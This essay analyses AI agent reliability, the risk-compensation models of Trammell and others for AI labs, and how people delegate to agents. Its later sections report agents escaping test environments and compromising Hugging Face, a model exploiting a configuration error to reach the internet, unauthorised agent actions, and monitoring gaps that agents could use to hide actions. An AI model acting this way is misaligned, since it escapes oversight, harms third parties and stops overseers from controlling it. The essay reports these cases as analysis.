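If reliability were the same as capability, the rapid capability gains since 2024 should have improved every part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues checked this on two benchmarks with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks, such as searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found mistakes in the other 24.

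Each agent tried each task five times under identical conditions. Further runs tested robustness with five rewordings of each instruction and a 20% chance of tool failure. Each agent also rated its confidence after finishing, and a language model checked the records for broken rules.

Over those two years, accuracy rose a great deal and overall reliability only a little. On τ-bench the improvement was moderate, and on GAIA there was hardly any. The parts of reliability moved differently:

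| Part of reliability | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Consistency of results | Still low; little improvement |
| Robustness to tool failures and new data formats | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest improvement; varies widely between models |
| Calibration | Noticeable improvement |
| Discrimination (higher confidence when right) | Generally better on τ-bench; no better on GAIA, and sometimes worse |
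| Rule-keeping | Far fewer violations |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its behavior varies more from run to run. The scoring may also contribute, because it counts a model that always fails a task as consistent, and weaker models do this more often. But the scoring doesn't explain why the best models still solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's choices, so the inconsistency may be greater in normal use.

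The improvement in rule-keeping is harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable model from each company had the best record, which suggests that capability improves behaviour. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests of agents under pressure, the combinations of model and software that finished more jobs overstepped their limits no less often. The two results may be compatible, since Rabanser and colleagues compared models across two years while Zhang and colleagues compared four models with each other. Companies also train models to follow rules, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that this training explains the progress in calibration and rule-keeping. They can't confirm it because the companies keep their methods private. If they're right, greater capability didn't cause those gains, even though it increased at the same time.

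In an appendix, they answer the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They grant that a model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, since it always succeeds, and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two equally accurate models can also differ in how predictably they fail.

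This reply is convincing about any particular moment. It is weaker as a forecast, because as models improve at a fixed job, such as processing refunds, they do approach perfect accuracy, where the distinction disappears. The reply also leaves out a bigger gap in the objection, which is that an agent with perfect accuracy has finished every task in the test but might have broken rules along the way, and might fail as soon as someone attacks it or changes its tools.

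Rabanser and colleagues also recommend studying reliability as "a basis for accelerating model development, not a distraction from it". To someone worried about the pace of AI development, this confirms that reliability research can increase capability even when the two are measurably different.

### When a safety score measures capability

The same overlap makes it hard to tell whether a developer's safety work has achieved anything. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting capability progress as if it were safety progress, and introduces a statistical check for it.

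They first collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. This first component accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. A model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others, so a single number could represent its general capability.

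They then ranked the models by that number, ranked them again by their scores on a safety benchmark, and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100% for identical rankings and zero for unrelated ones. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

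Scores on some benchmarks that people treated as measures of alignment rose with general capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades another model's conversational answers, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Each score correlated about as strongly with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore have raised either score by training a bigger model and called the result progress on alignment.

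The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the best, so the percentages describe an older generation of models. The method is less dated but has limits. A high correlation doesn't prove that capability raises the safety score, because the companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random scores, for example, would have a low correlation with capability.

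They also found that people are bad at guessing which benchmarks will be independent of capability, and the answer can depend on the details of the metric. For example, Rabanser and colleagues summarise predictability with the Brier score, which in their version is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. If it becomes right 90% of the time and always reports 90%, it scores 0.91. Its calibration was perfect in both cases, so the whole improvement came from accuracy. The agent would not have improved on a measure of discrimination.

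Rising accuracy automatically raises one of the three parts of Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score somewhat. This makes it more striking that the overall score improved only slightly over two years.

There is at least some evidence that researchers can improve robustness to attack separately from general capability. Ren and colleagues cite methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. A developer who wants to change the balance between safety and capability would look for methods like these.

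### Long horizons and real jobs

The gap between what models can do and what people can rely on them to do is still large in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has been testing models on its staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and grading the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that October's leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

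The marks include partial credit, so an average of 65% does not mean that about two-thirds of the work was ready to use. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models had met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot in how useful their work is.

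Some of the weaknesses Hong found, such as struggling to pick out the key findings in a piece of research and reusing existing ideas, look like a lack of ability. Others, such as relying on a first attempt, are closer to failures to check their work. METR's update had a similar result on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

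Progress on paid work has nonetheless been fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold rise in about a year. On the reliability scale where 90% is one nine and 99% is two, that is about a quarter of one nine, and most of the agent's projects still fall short of a professional's work.

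Companies' internal figures also suggest that success on clean test problems doesn't fully carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured in-house with METR-style estimates, which forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The charts may still be right about the narrower kind of task that METR uses, though Naam takes the gap as proof that they are wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while a company's tasks often depend on knowledge that only its staff have, so an agent can fail at them because it lacks that knowledge rather than because it is erratic.

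### Which parts come with capability

Success on long tasks is the part of reliability most closely tied to capability. Being able to complete a task with many steps means making fewer errors and recovering from more of them, so anyone who improves these makes AI more powerful, whatever their motive. Handling tool failures and unfamiliar data formats also seems closely tied to capability, since most current models already do it well in tests.

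Calibration and rule-keeping have improved alongside capability, but the link is probably looser. Developers can train for both, and a model could do excellent work while breaking rules or overstating its confidence. Consistency between runs and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones have improved so little that greater capability evidently isn't enough to produce them. Capability also doesn't limit how bad a failure can be. Unless someone restricts its access, a more capable agent with access to a company's database can do more damage in one mistake than a less capable one.

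Some gains in reliability even reduce capability. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 900 right. Its developer then teaches it to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and it hands 150 tasks back to its user, including 80 of the 100 it would have failed. It now completes 830 tasks correctly, so its score on a benchmark that counts only correct answers would fall from 90% to 83%. But the new version is safer, because it fails only 20 of the 850 tasks it attempts, and its failure rate on attempted tasks drops from 10% to 2.4%.

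## Does making AI safer lead developers to take bigger risks with it?

A lower failure rate reduces harm as long as people keep using AI in the same way. But a developer that has made its AI safer may respond by building a more powerful system, or by releasing one it would otherwise have held back. This would be a case of risk compensation, and economists have debated the size of such effects since the 1970s.

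In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment, such as seat belts, that US law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman concluded that the rules hadn't reduced deaths, because drivers had offset nearly all of the benefit by driving more dangerously. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were.

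Many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no risk compensation. The evidence for a large effect is strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of competition in AI, thinks risk compensation usually takes away some, but not all, of the benefit of inventions like seat belts and bicycle helmets.

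The economist Philip Trammell, who has modelled risk compensation in AI, doesn't think the negative results refute the idea. He repeats a well-known thought experiment in which seat belts are illegal and every steering wheel has metal spikes pointing at the driver's chest. Drivers would obviously take more care. Compensation may also be slow, because drivers take time to notice that cars have become safer and governments take time to raise speed limits. A study that counts crashes soon after a new safety rule could therefore miss most of the response.

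### A lab with no rivals

Trammell's model has a single AI lab, which decides how capable a system to deploy. *C* stands for capability, including how widely the lab deploys the system, and *S* for the amount of safety work that people outside the lab have already done. The system either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is

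survival = e^(−*C*/*S*).

More capability lowers survival and more safety work raises it. With no capability at all, survival is certain.

The lab values a catastrophe at zero and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without AI. Trammell chooses the units so that each extra unit of capability adds one unit of value. The lab therefore maximises

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A small increase in capability raises the value of surviving by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit, and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion of 1/*S* per unit. The lab does best by adding capability until the two are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*, or

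*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is less than *k*, the lab deploys nothing, because the risk from deploying any capability would outweigh the gain. Otherwise, substituting the lab's choice into the first formula gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). If *k* is positive, this probability falls as *S* rises.

With *k* = 1, raising *S* from 1 to 2 to 4 lowers survival from 100% to 61% to 47%. When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of capability becomes half as dangerous, so the lab doubles *C* + *k* from 2 to 4. Because *k* stays at 1, capability triples from 1 to 3. Total danger rises because capability triples while the danger per unit only halves. If the lab had left capability at 1, survival would have risen to 78%.

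As safety work increases, the lab accepts a lower chance of survival in exchange for a better life if it survives. This is rational by its own standards, because its expected value rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9. If the people running the lab thought life without AI was as bad as a catastrophe (*k* = 0), the chance of survival would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. Safety work would raise that chance only if they thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe.

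These percentages depend on the formula and on the assumption that the lab can always gain more by adding capability, so they aren't forecasts. That assumption is unrealistic because a more capable system eventually costs more than it brings in, even if it is perfectly safe. Trammell therefore adds an upper limit to capability. The table shows the effect of a limit of 3, again with *k* = 1.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
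|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the limit, survival falls at first and then recovers. Once the lab has as much capability as it can use, it can't respond to further safety work by adding more, so all of that work improves survival. But survival was last at 61% when *S* was 2, and it doesn't return to that level until *S* reaches 6.

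Trammell compares this with the history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer would crash than do today. Making them safe enough for ordinary passengers therefore increased the number of crashes. Later safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, and airlines had little reason to offset this by taking more risks, because even the most reckless flying would offer passengers only slightly cheaper tickets and save them the few minutes spent on the safety video.

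The same reasoning may explain why compensation seems so strong in NASCAR. Racing drivers gain much more from going faster than ordinary drivers do, because even a slight increase in speed makes them noticeably more likely to win. It is therefore worth it for them to use any extra safety to drive faster.

Trammell thinks the sudden change at the limit is artificial. Concern about safety probably always restrains people a little, so making planes 1% safer might still make pilots slightly more careless or lead people to fly slightly more. He expects the extra risk-taking to cancel only part of the safety gain in most cases. But he thinks it can outweigh the gain where life without the technology is much better than the catastrophe and people use the technology far less than they would if it were safe.

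### Labs that race

Competition gives a lab another reason to convert safety into capability. Suppose two labs are racing to build the same kind of system, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and survival follows Trammell's formula. A lab gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe. The first lab then maximises

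*C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂) × e^(−*C*₁/*S*),

and the second lab does the same for its own capability. Each lab's best response to the other is to choose *C* = *S*/2, so survival is e^(−1/2), or 61%, whatever the value of *S*. If safety work doubles from 2 to 4, both labs double their capability from 1 to 2 and the benefit disappears. They would both be safer if they stayed at 1, where survival would be 78%. But a lab that stayed there alone would see its chance of winning fall from a half to a third.

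In this example, each lab regards its rival's victory as no better than a catastrophe. If each lab valued a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own, both would choose less capability and the chance of survival would be 78%. More safety work still wouldn't improve that chance, because the labs would again use all of it to compete.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues modeled how companies trade off safety against performance, and Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web app. In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a company can achieve. A safety breakthrough raises these limits, so a company could be safer at the same performance. But companies may use the breakthrough to increase performance instead, to avoid losing to rivals that do so. In some versions of the model, this competition eliminates the entire safety benefit.

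The model also has a counterpart to Trammell's limit, a "performance boundary" beyond which better performance is too expensive. Companies that care little about safety are already at the boundary, so a safety breakthrough always reduces risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety stay well below the boundary, and a small breakthrough may only encourage them to be more reckless. Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when companies are careless.

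Modeling Cooperation notes that a breakthrough can leave the world in more danger in the model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. It calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks they are highly unlikely to hold in practice. The criticism of the first assumption also applies to Trammell's result, because safety work in his formula makes every level of capability less dangerous. A technique that worked only on weaker systems would give the lab in his model much less reason to deploy stronger ones. The criticism of the second assumption doesn't apply to his result, because that lab has no rivals. His aeroplane example also suggests that accidents can rise when a technology first becomes safe enough to use, even if they don't keep rising forever.

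Competition also complicates attempts to help the more careful developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. A developer's odds of avoiding disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*^*α* ÷ *p*^*θ*,

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is its performance and *A* is how productive safety research is. The exponent *α* measures how quickly safety improves with spending, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance increases. Performance in turn grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power *β*.

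When the developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, that is, if the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety spending removes it. Jensen and colleagues also looked at developers that disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes everyone safer, but if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes everyone less safe. In their model, a very large subsidy to any single developer improves safety, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety.

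### The dangerous valley

In these models, a catastrophe harms the labs too, but they may not count all the harm it does to others. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which an AI system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society.

Suppose that deploying a system would earn its developer $10 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion, which is everything it has. The developer benefits from deploying the system if the probability of catastrophe is below 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. Society would gain $50 billion from the system but lose $50 trillion in a catastrophe, so it should accept a probability of at most 0.1%. The valley is the range from 0.1% to 10%, where deploying the system benefits the developer but is too risky for society.

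At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the developer doesn't deploy the system, so society faces no risk from it. If researchers reduce the chance to 5%, the developer deploys the system and society faces that 5% risk. Researchers would have to make the system another 50 times safer before deploying it left society better off than not deploying it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would wait for that improvement before deploying.

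This is a better argument for regulation than against safety work. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a government block a deployment, and stronger security to stop reckless groups from stealing AI models. They also expect that people can manage the problem well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. The valley applies to training as well as release, since a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous while it is still being trained. A developer that makes training safer may therefore start or continue a training run it would otherwise have called off.

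### Are developers holding back?

All these arguments hold only if safety concerns are slowing developers down. One commenter on Trammell's work objected that developers weren't holding back. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't speed them up, so it reduces risk. The commenter thought developers might keep going at full speed until AI brought either disaster or success.

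The commenter also considered a future in which developers do hold back but earlier safety work makes them less worried. Even then, the greatest danger might come from whichever developer most underestimates the risk. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it could still do good.

Trammell largely accepted that safety concerns weren't restraining developers much at the time, but he thought there was a good chance that this would change. When AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, companies had little safety reason to limit them. But with a system that might bring enormous benefits and also carried a large risk, a developer would want to go much further than it dared.

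By August 2026 OpenAI was holding back at least somewhat. It promised to slow work on Astra, a model in development, until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this slowdown as possibly a first for a leading AI company. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and in July its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

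In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

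A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is one kind of reliability, but OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

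OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had barred internet access, tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

These events meet Trammell's condition. OpenAI wanted to go further, safety concerns stopped it, and it continued once it had better safeguards. OpenAI would probably not have paused if its containment had worked from the start. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires sufficient safeguards during development too. These rules are sensible, but they mean that better safeguards allow OpenAI to build and release more capable models.

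The pauses were short, however, lasting two weeks and about eleven days. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, 25 days of progress lengthens AI time horizons by about 17%. OpenAI probably lost less than that because it continued smaller training runs, although the delays to its largest run and to GPT-6.1 Astra may have set it back more. A company that gives up a few weeks of progress looks closer to its limit than to the middle of Trammell's range, so most of the benefit of better safeguards may have gone into safety.

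The length of a pause is only a rough measure of restraint. A company that didn't care about safety might also have dropped its monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation being monitored.

Anthropic stated the reasoning behind risk compensation more directly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in mid-August it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. But about two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that, after its models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks.

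Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long this restraint lasts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. If that mechanism set a firm limit on capability, it could act like the cap in Trammell's model and stop developers from offsetting each safety gain by building something more powerful.

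### Misjudged risks and delayed responses

The developers in the models so far know how dangerous their systems are, but Trammell also considers a lab that believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have. This lab chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k* instead of *S* − *k*. With *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, it deploys a capability of 3 and expects a 47% chance of survival, but the true chance is 22%. If the lab learned the true risk, it would cut its capability to 1, and the chance of survival would rise to 61%. Better evidence about danger can therefore reduce risk even if it doesn't make any system safer, as the commenter on Trammell's work suggested.

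Overconfidence of this kind doesn't change the direction of Trammell's result, since survival still falls as safety work increases. Misjudging how much each new piece of safety work helps matters more. A lab that overestimates a technique's effectiveness will compensate too much, while a lab that underestimates it will compensate too little, so more of the benefit will go into survival.

Safety work can create false confidence in several ways. Guest and colleagues point out that training can make a system look aligned without making it so, and that a method may work well on today's systems but fail on more capable ones. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned when Microsoft released it in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make it behave better. But Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the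 world that Microsoft didn't, because the chatbot's failures did little harm and alerted many people to the problem.

OpenAI's safeguards have had hidden weaknesses too. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, Reuters reported. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes. A company that relied on this monitoring when deciding what to train would have been taking a larger risk than it realised.

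Trammell's basic model also leaves out the lab's own safety work. If outsiders do more safety work, the lab may do less, which would reduce the benefit even if the lab didn't increase capability. Modeling Cooperation notes that the safety-performance tradeoff model doesn't account for the possibility that safety research helps developers find new technologies and so raises the performance boundary itself.

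Finally, the models leave out how long developers take to respond. In Trammell's example, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 eventually lowers survival from 61% to 47%, but survival is 78% until the lab deploys something more capable. A long delay gives people time to add further safeguards or pass laws. It also makes compensation hard to detect, because a safety researcher who sees no change in the months after publishing a technique can't rule out a response years later. But the delay may be very short when a company has stopped work to wait for better safeguards, since it can resume as soon as it thinks they are ready.

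## Do people hand over more authority as AI makes fewer mistakes?

Like developers, the companies, professionals and governments that use AI may respond to safer AI by taking bigger risks. They decide how much it does alone, and many people assume these users would delegate more if it made fewer mistakes. If so, the effect of greater reliability on harm depends on how much more they delegate.

Economists would call the size of this response an elasticity. Suppose that the number of tasks people delegate is proportional to *f*^(−*ε*), where *f* is the failure rate and *ε* is the elasticity. The number of failures is tasks times failure rate, so it is proportional to

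*f*^(1 − *ε*).

If *ε* is 0, people delegate the same amount as before, so a tenfold drop in the failure rate cuts total failures tenfold. If *ε* is 0.5, the same drop leads people to delegate about three times as many tasks, and total failures fall by about two-thirds. If *ε* is more than 1, total failures rise because delegation grows by more than the failure rate falls. The available data on AI agents provide some evidence about *ε*, but not a value for it.

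### Ten steps, then a person

Companies that build agents for real use seem to restrict them because of concerns about reliability. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 systems for which they had an answer, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The sample is small enough that the 68% figure could easily be off by 12 percentage points.

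Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the agent's work in advance. One agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the plan. Another agent investigates software failures, but it can only read the company's systems and write reports for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment.

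The teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and extra steps took time. When asked for their top development priority, 38% of practitioners chose a category combining reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

This supports the idea that teams delegate less because agents are unreliable, but it doesn't show that teams would remove the limits if their agents improved. Some limits come from old software and security rules, which a better model wouldn't change. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues think human review may remain a deliberate part of the design. They also studied only systems that had reached users, so a company that let its agent act without limits and then abandoned it would be missing from the results.

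Ordinary users worry about reliability too. In December 2025, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Unreliability was the most common concern (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). People could raise several concerns, and for many, unreliability wasn't the main one.

The interviewer asked people how AI might develop in ways that went against their values, not what would persuade them to delegate more. But some answers suggest that reliability wouldn't be enough to persuade them. The concern about autonomy included AI making decisions without oversight, and someone who objects to that may object just as much if the decisions are good.

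Unreliability also doesn't stop people from relying on AI. Nearly half of the lawyers in the survey mentioned running into it, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had helped them make better decisions. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found something similar in Claude conversations from April and May 2026, which it studied in a pilot programme described by Anthropic. In more than half, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word.

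### How autonomy grows with experience

The most detailed data on delegation come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. It originally asked for approval before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

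Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for signs of trouble. They have given the agent more authority but still supervise it, although interruption rates don't measure how well they do so.

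These figures don't show that users came to trust the agent because it was reliable. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who used the agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Others may just have taken a while to change a setting they found inconvenient.

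Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked without stopping. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. But people may need weeks to notice that a new model makes fewer mistakes, so the growth would also be smooth if trust slowly followed reliability. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing rapidly.

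Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions is consistent with staff delegating more as the agent became more reliable, but it would also happen if they supervised the agent exactly as before and found less to correct.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours in METR's tests, it notes, whereas even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. It acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. In Ord's first model, an agent with a five-hour horizon at a 50% success rate has a horizon of only about four minutes at 99%, so users who keep agents on short tasks may be judging their reliability quite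 accurately.

Outside Claude Code, people supervised simple work more closely than complex work. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. This seems more likely to be because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one than because agents are more reliable at complex tasks.

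People don't always give AI more autonomy as they gain experience with it. gentic.news' *Anthropic Economic Index* reports that long-term Claude users increasingly prefer to work back and forth with the model rather than give it full autonomy. They also attempt higher-value tasks, according to Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report. They may therefore be trusting AI with more important work while staying closely involved.

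### A change of default

In August 2026, many Claude Code users' agents gained autonomy without a change of model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, Claude Code would stop asking for approval of each action in new sessions on most individual and team plans. Instead, an automated check would block actions that looked destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic also stopped charging these users for the check.

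Many users had already given up much of their control. They approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they think harder about what they want built than about whether a particular command is safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

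Reliability still played a part in the change. Anthropic justified the new default with tests in which the automated check caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Delegation therefore increased because a safeguard performed better, rather than the agent itself. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The change also supports the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A developer could release a far more reliable agent and keep the approval step, or remove the step from an agent that hadn't improved.

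### A diagnosis without a doctor

Regulators sometimes let AI act alone because they have evidence that it performs well. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, it detected about 87% of cases of more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of patients who didn't have it.

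The software works alone and misses about one case in eight, but its job is narrow. If it finds disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist, and if it doesn't, it recommends another screening in a year. A false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary appointment, and a later screening may catch a missed case, though some patients could lose sight in the meantime. Many patients at a primary care clinic might not otherwise have had their eyes examined.

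The level of reliability that justifies delegation therefore depends on how severe and reversible the failures are. Delegation is also easier to justify if a regulator can withdraw its permission, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. An agency that approves an AI system for one limited job on good evidence isn't committed to approving it for anything else.

### Would reliable autonomous weapons be acceptable?

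In February 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was pressing Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

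He gave different reasons for the two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better technology wouldn't remove. But he said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, but the department hadn't accepted.

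If Anthropic or anyone else makes such systems reliable, this part of the objection no longer applies. Amodei also said that the weapons would need proper oversight and guardrails, which didn't yet exist, and that without oversight they couldn't match the critical judgement of trained troops. That objection could remain even after the systems become reliable, but the government could meet this condition too, so his position is closer to a temporary refusal than a permanent one.

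Other objections don't depend on the error rate. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, as well as those designed to attack people. More reliable technology might make some weapons predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but the second would still apply because it rests on the view that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person.

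More reliable autonomous weapons could make it easier for a leader to use force illegally, perhaps against his own population. Without such weapons, he needs the cooperation of many soldiers, some of whom may refuse. Weapons that carried out every order perfectly would remove this obstacle.

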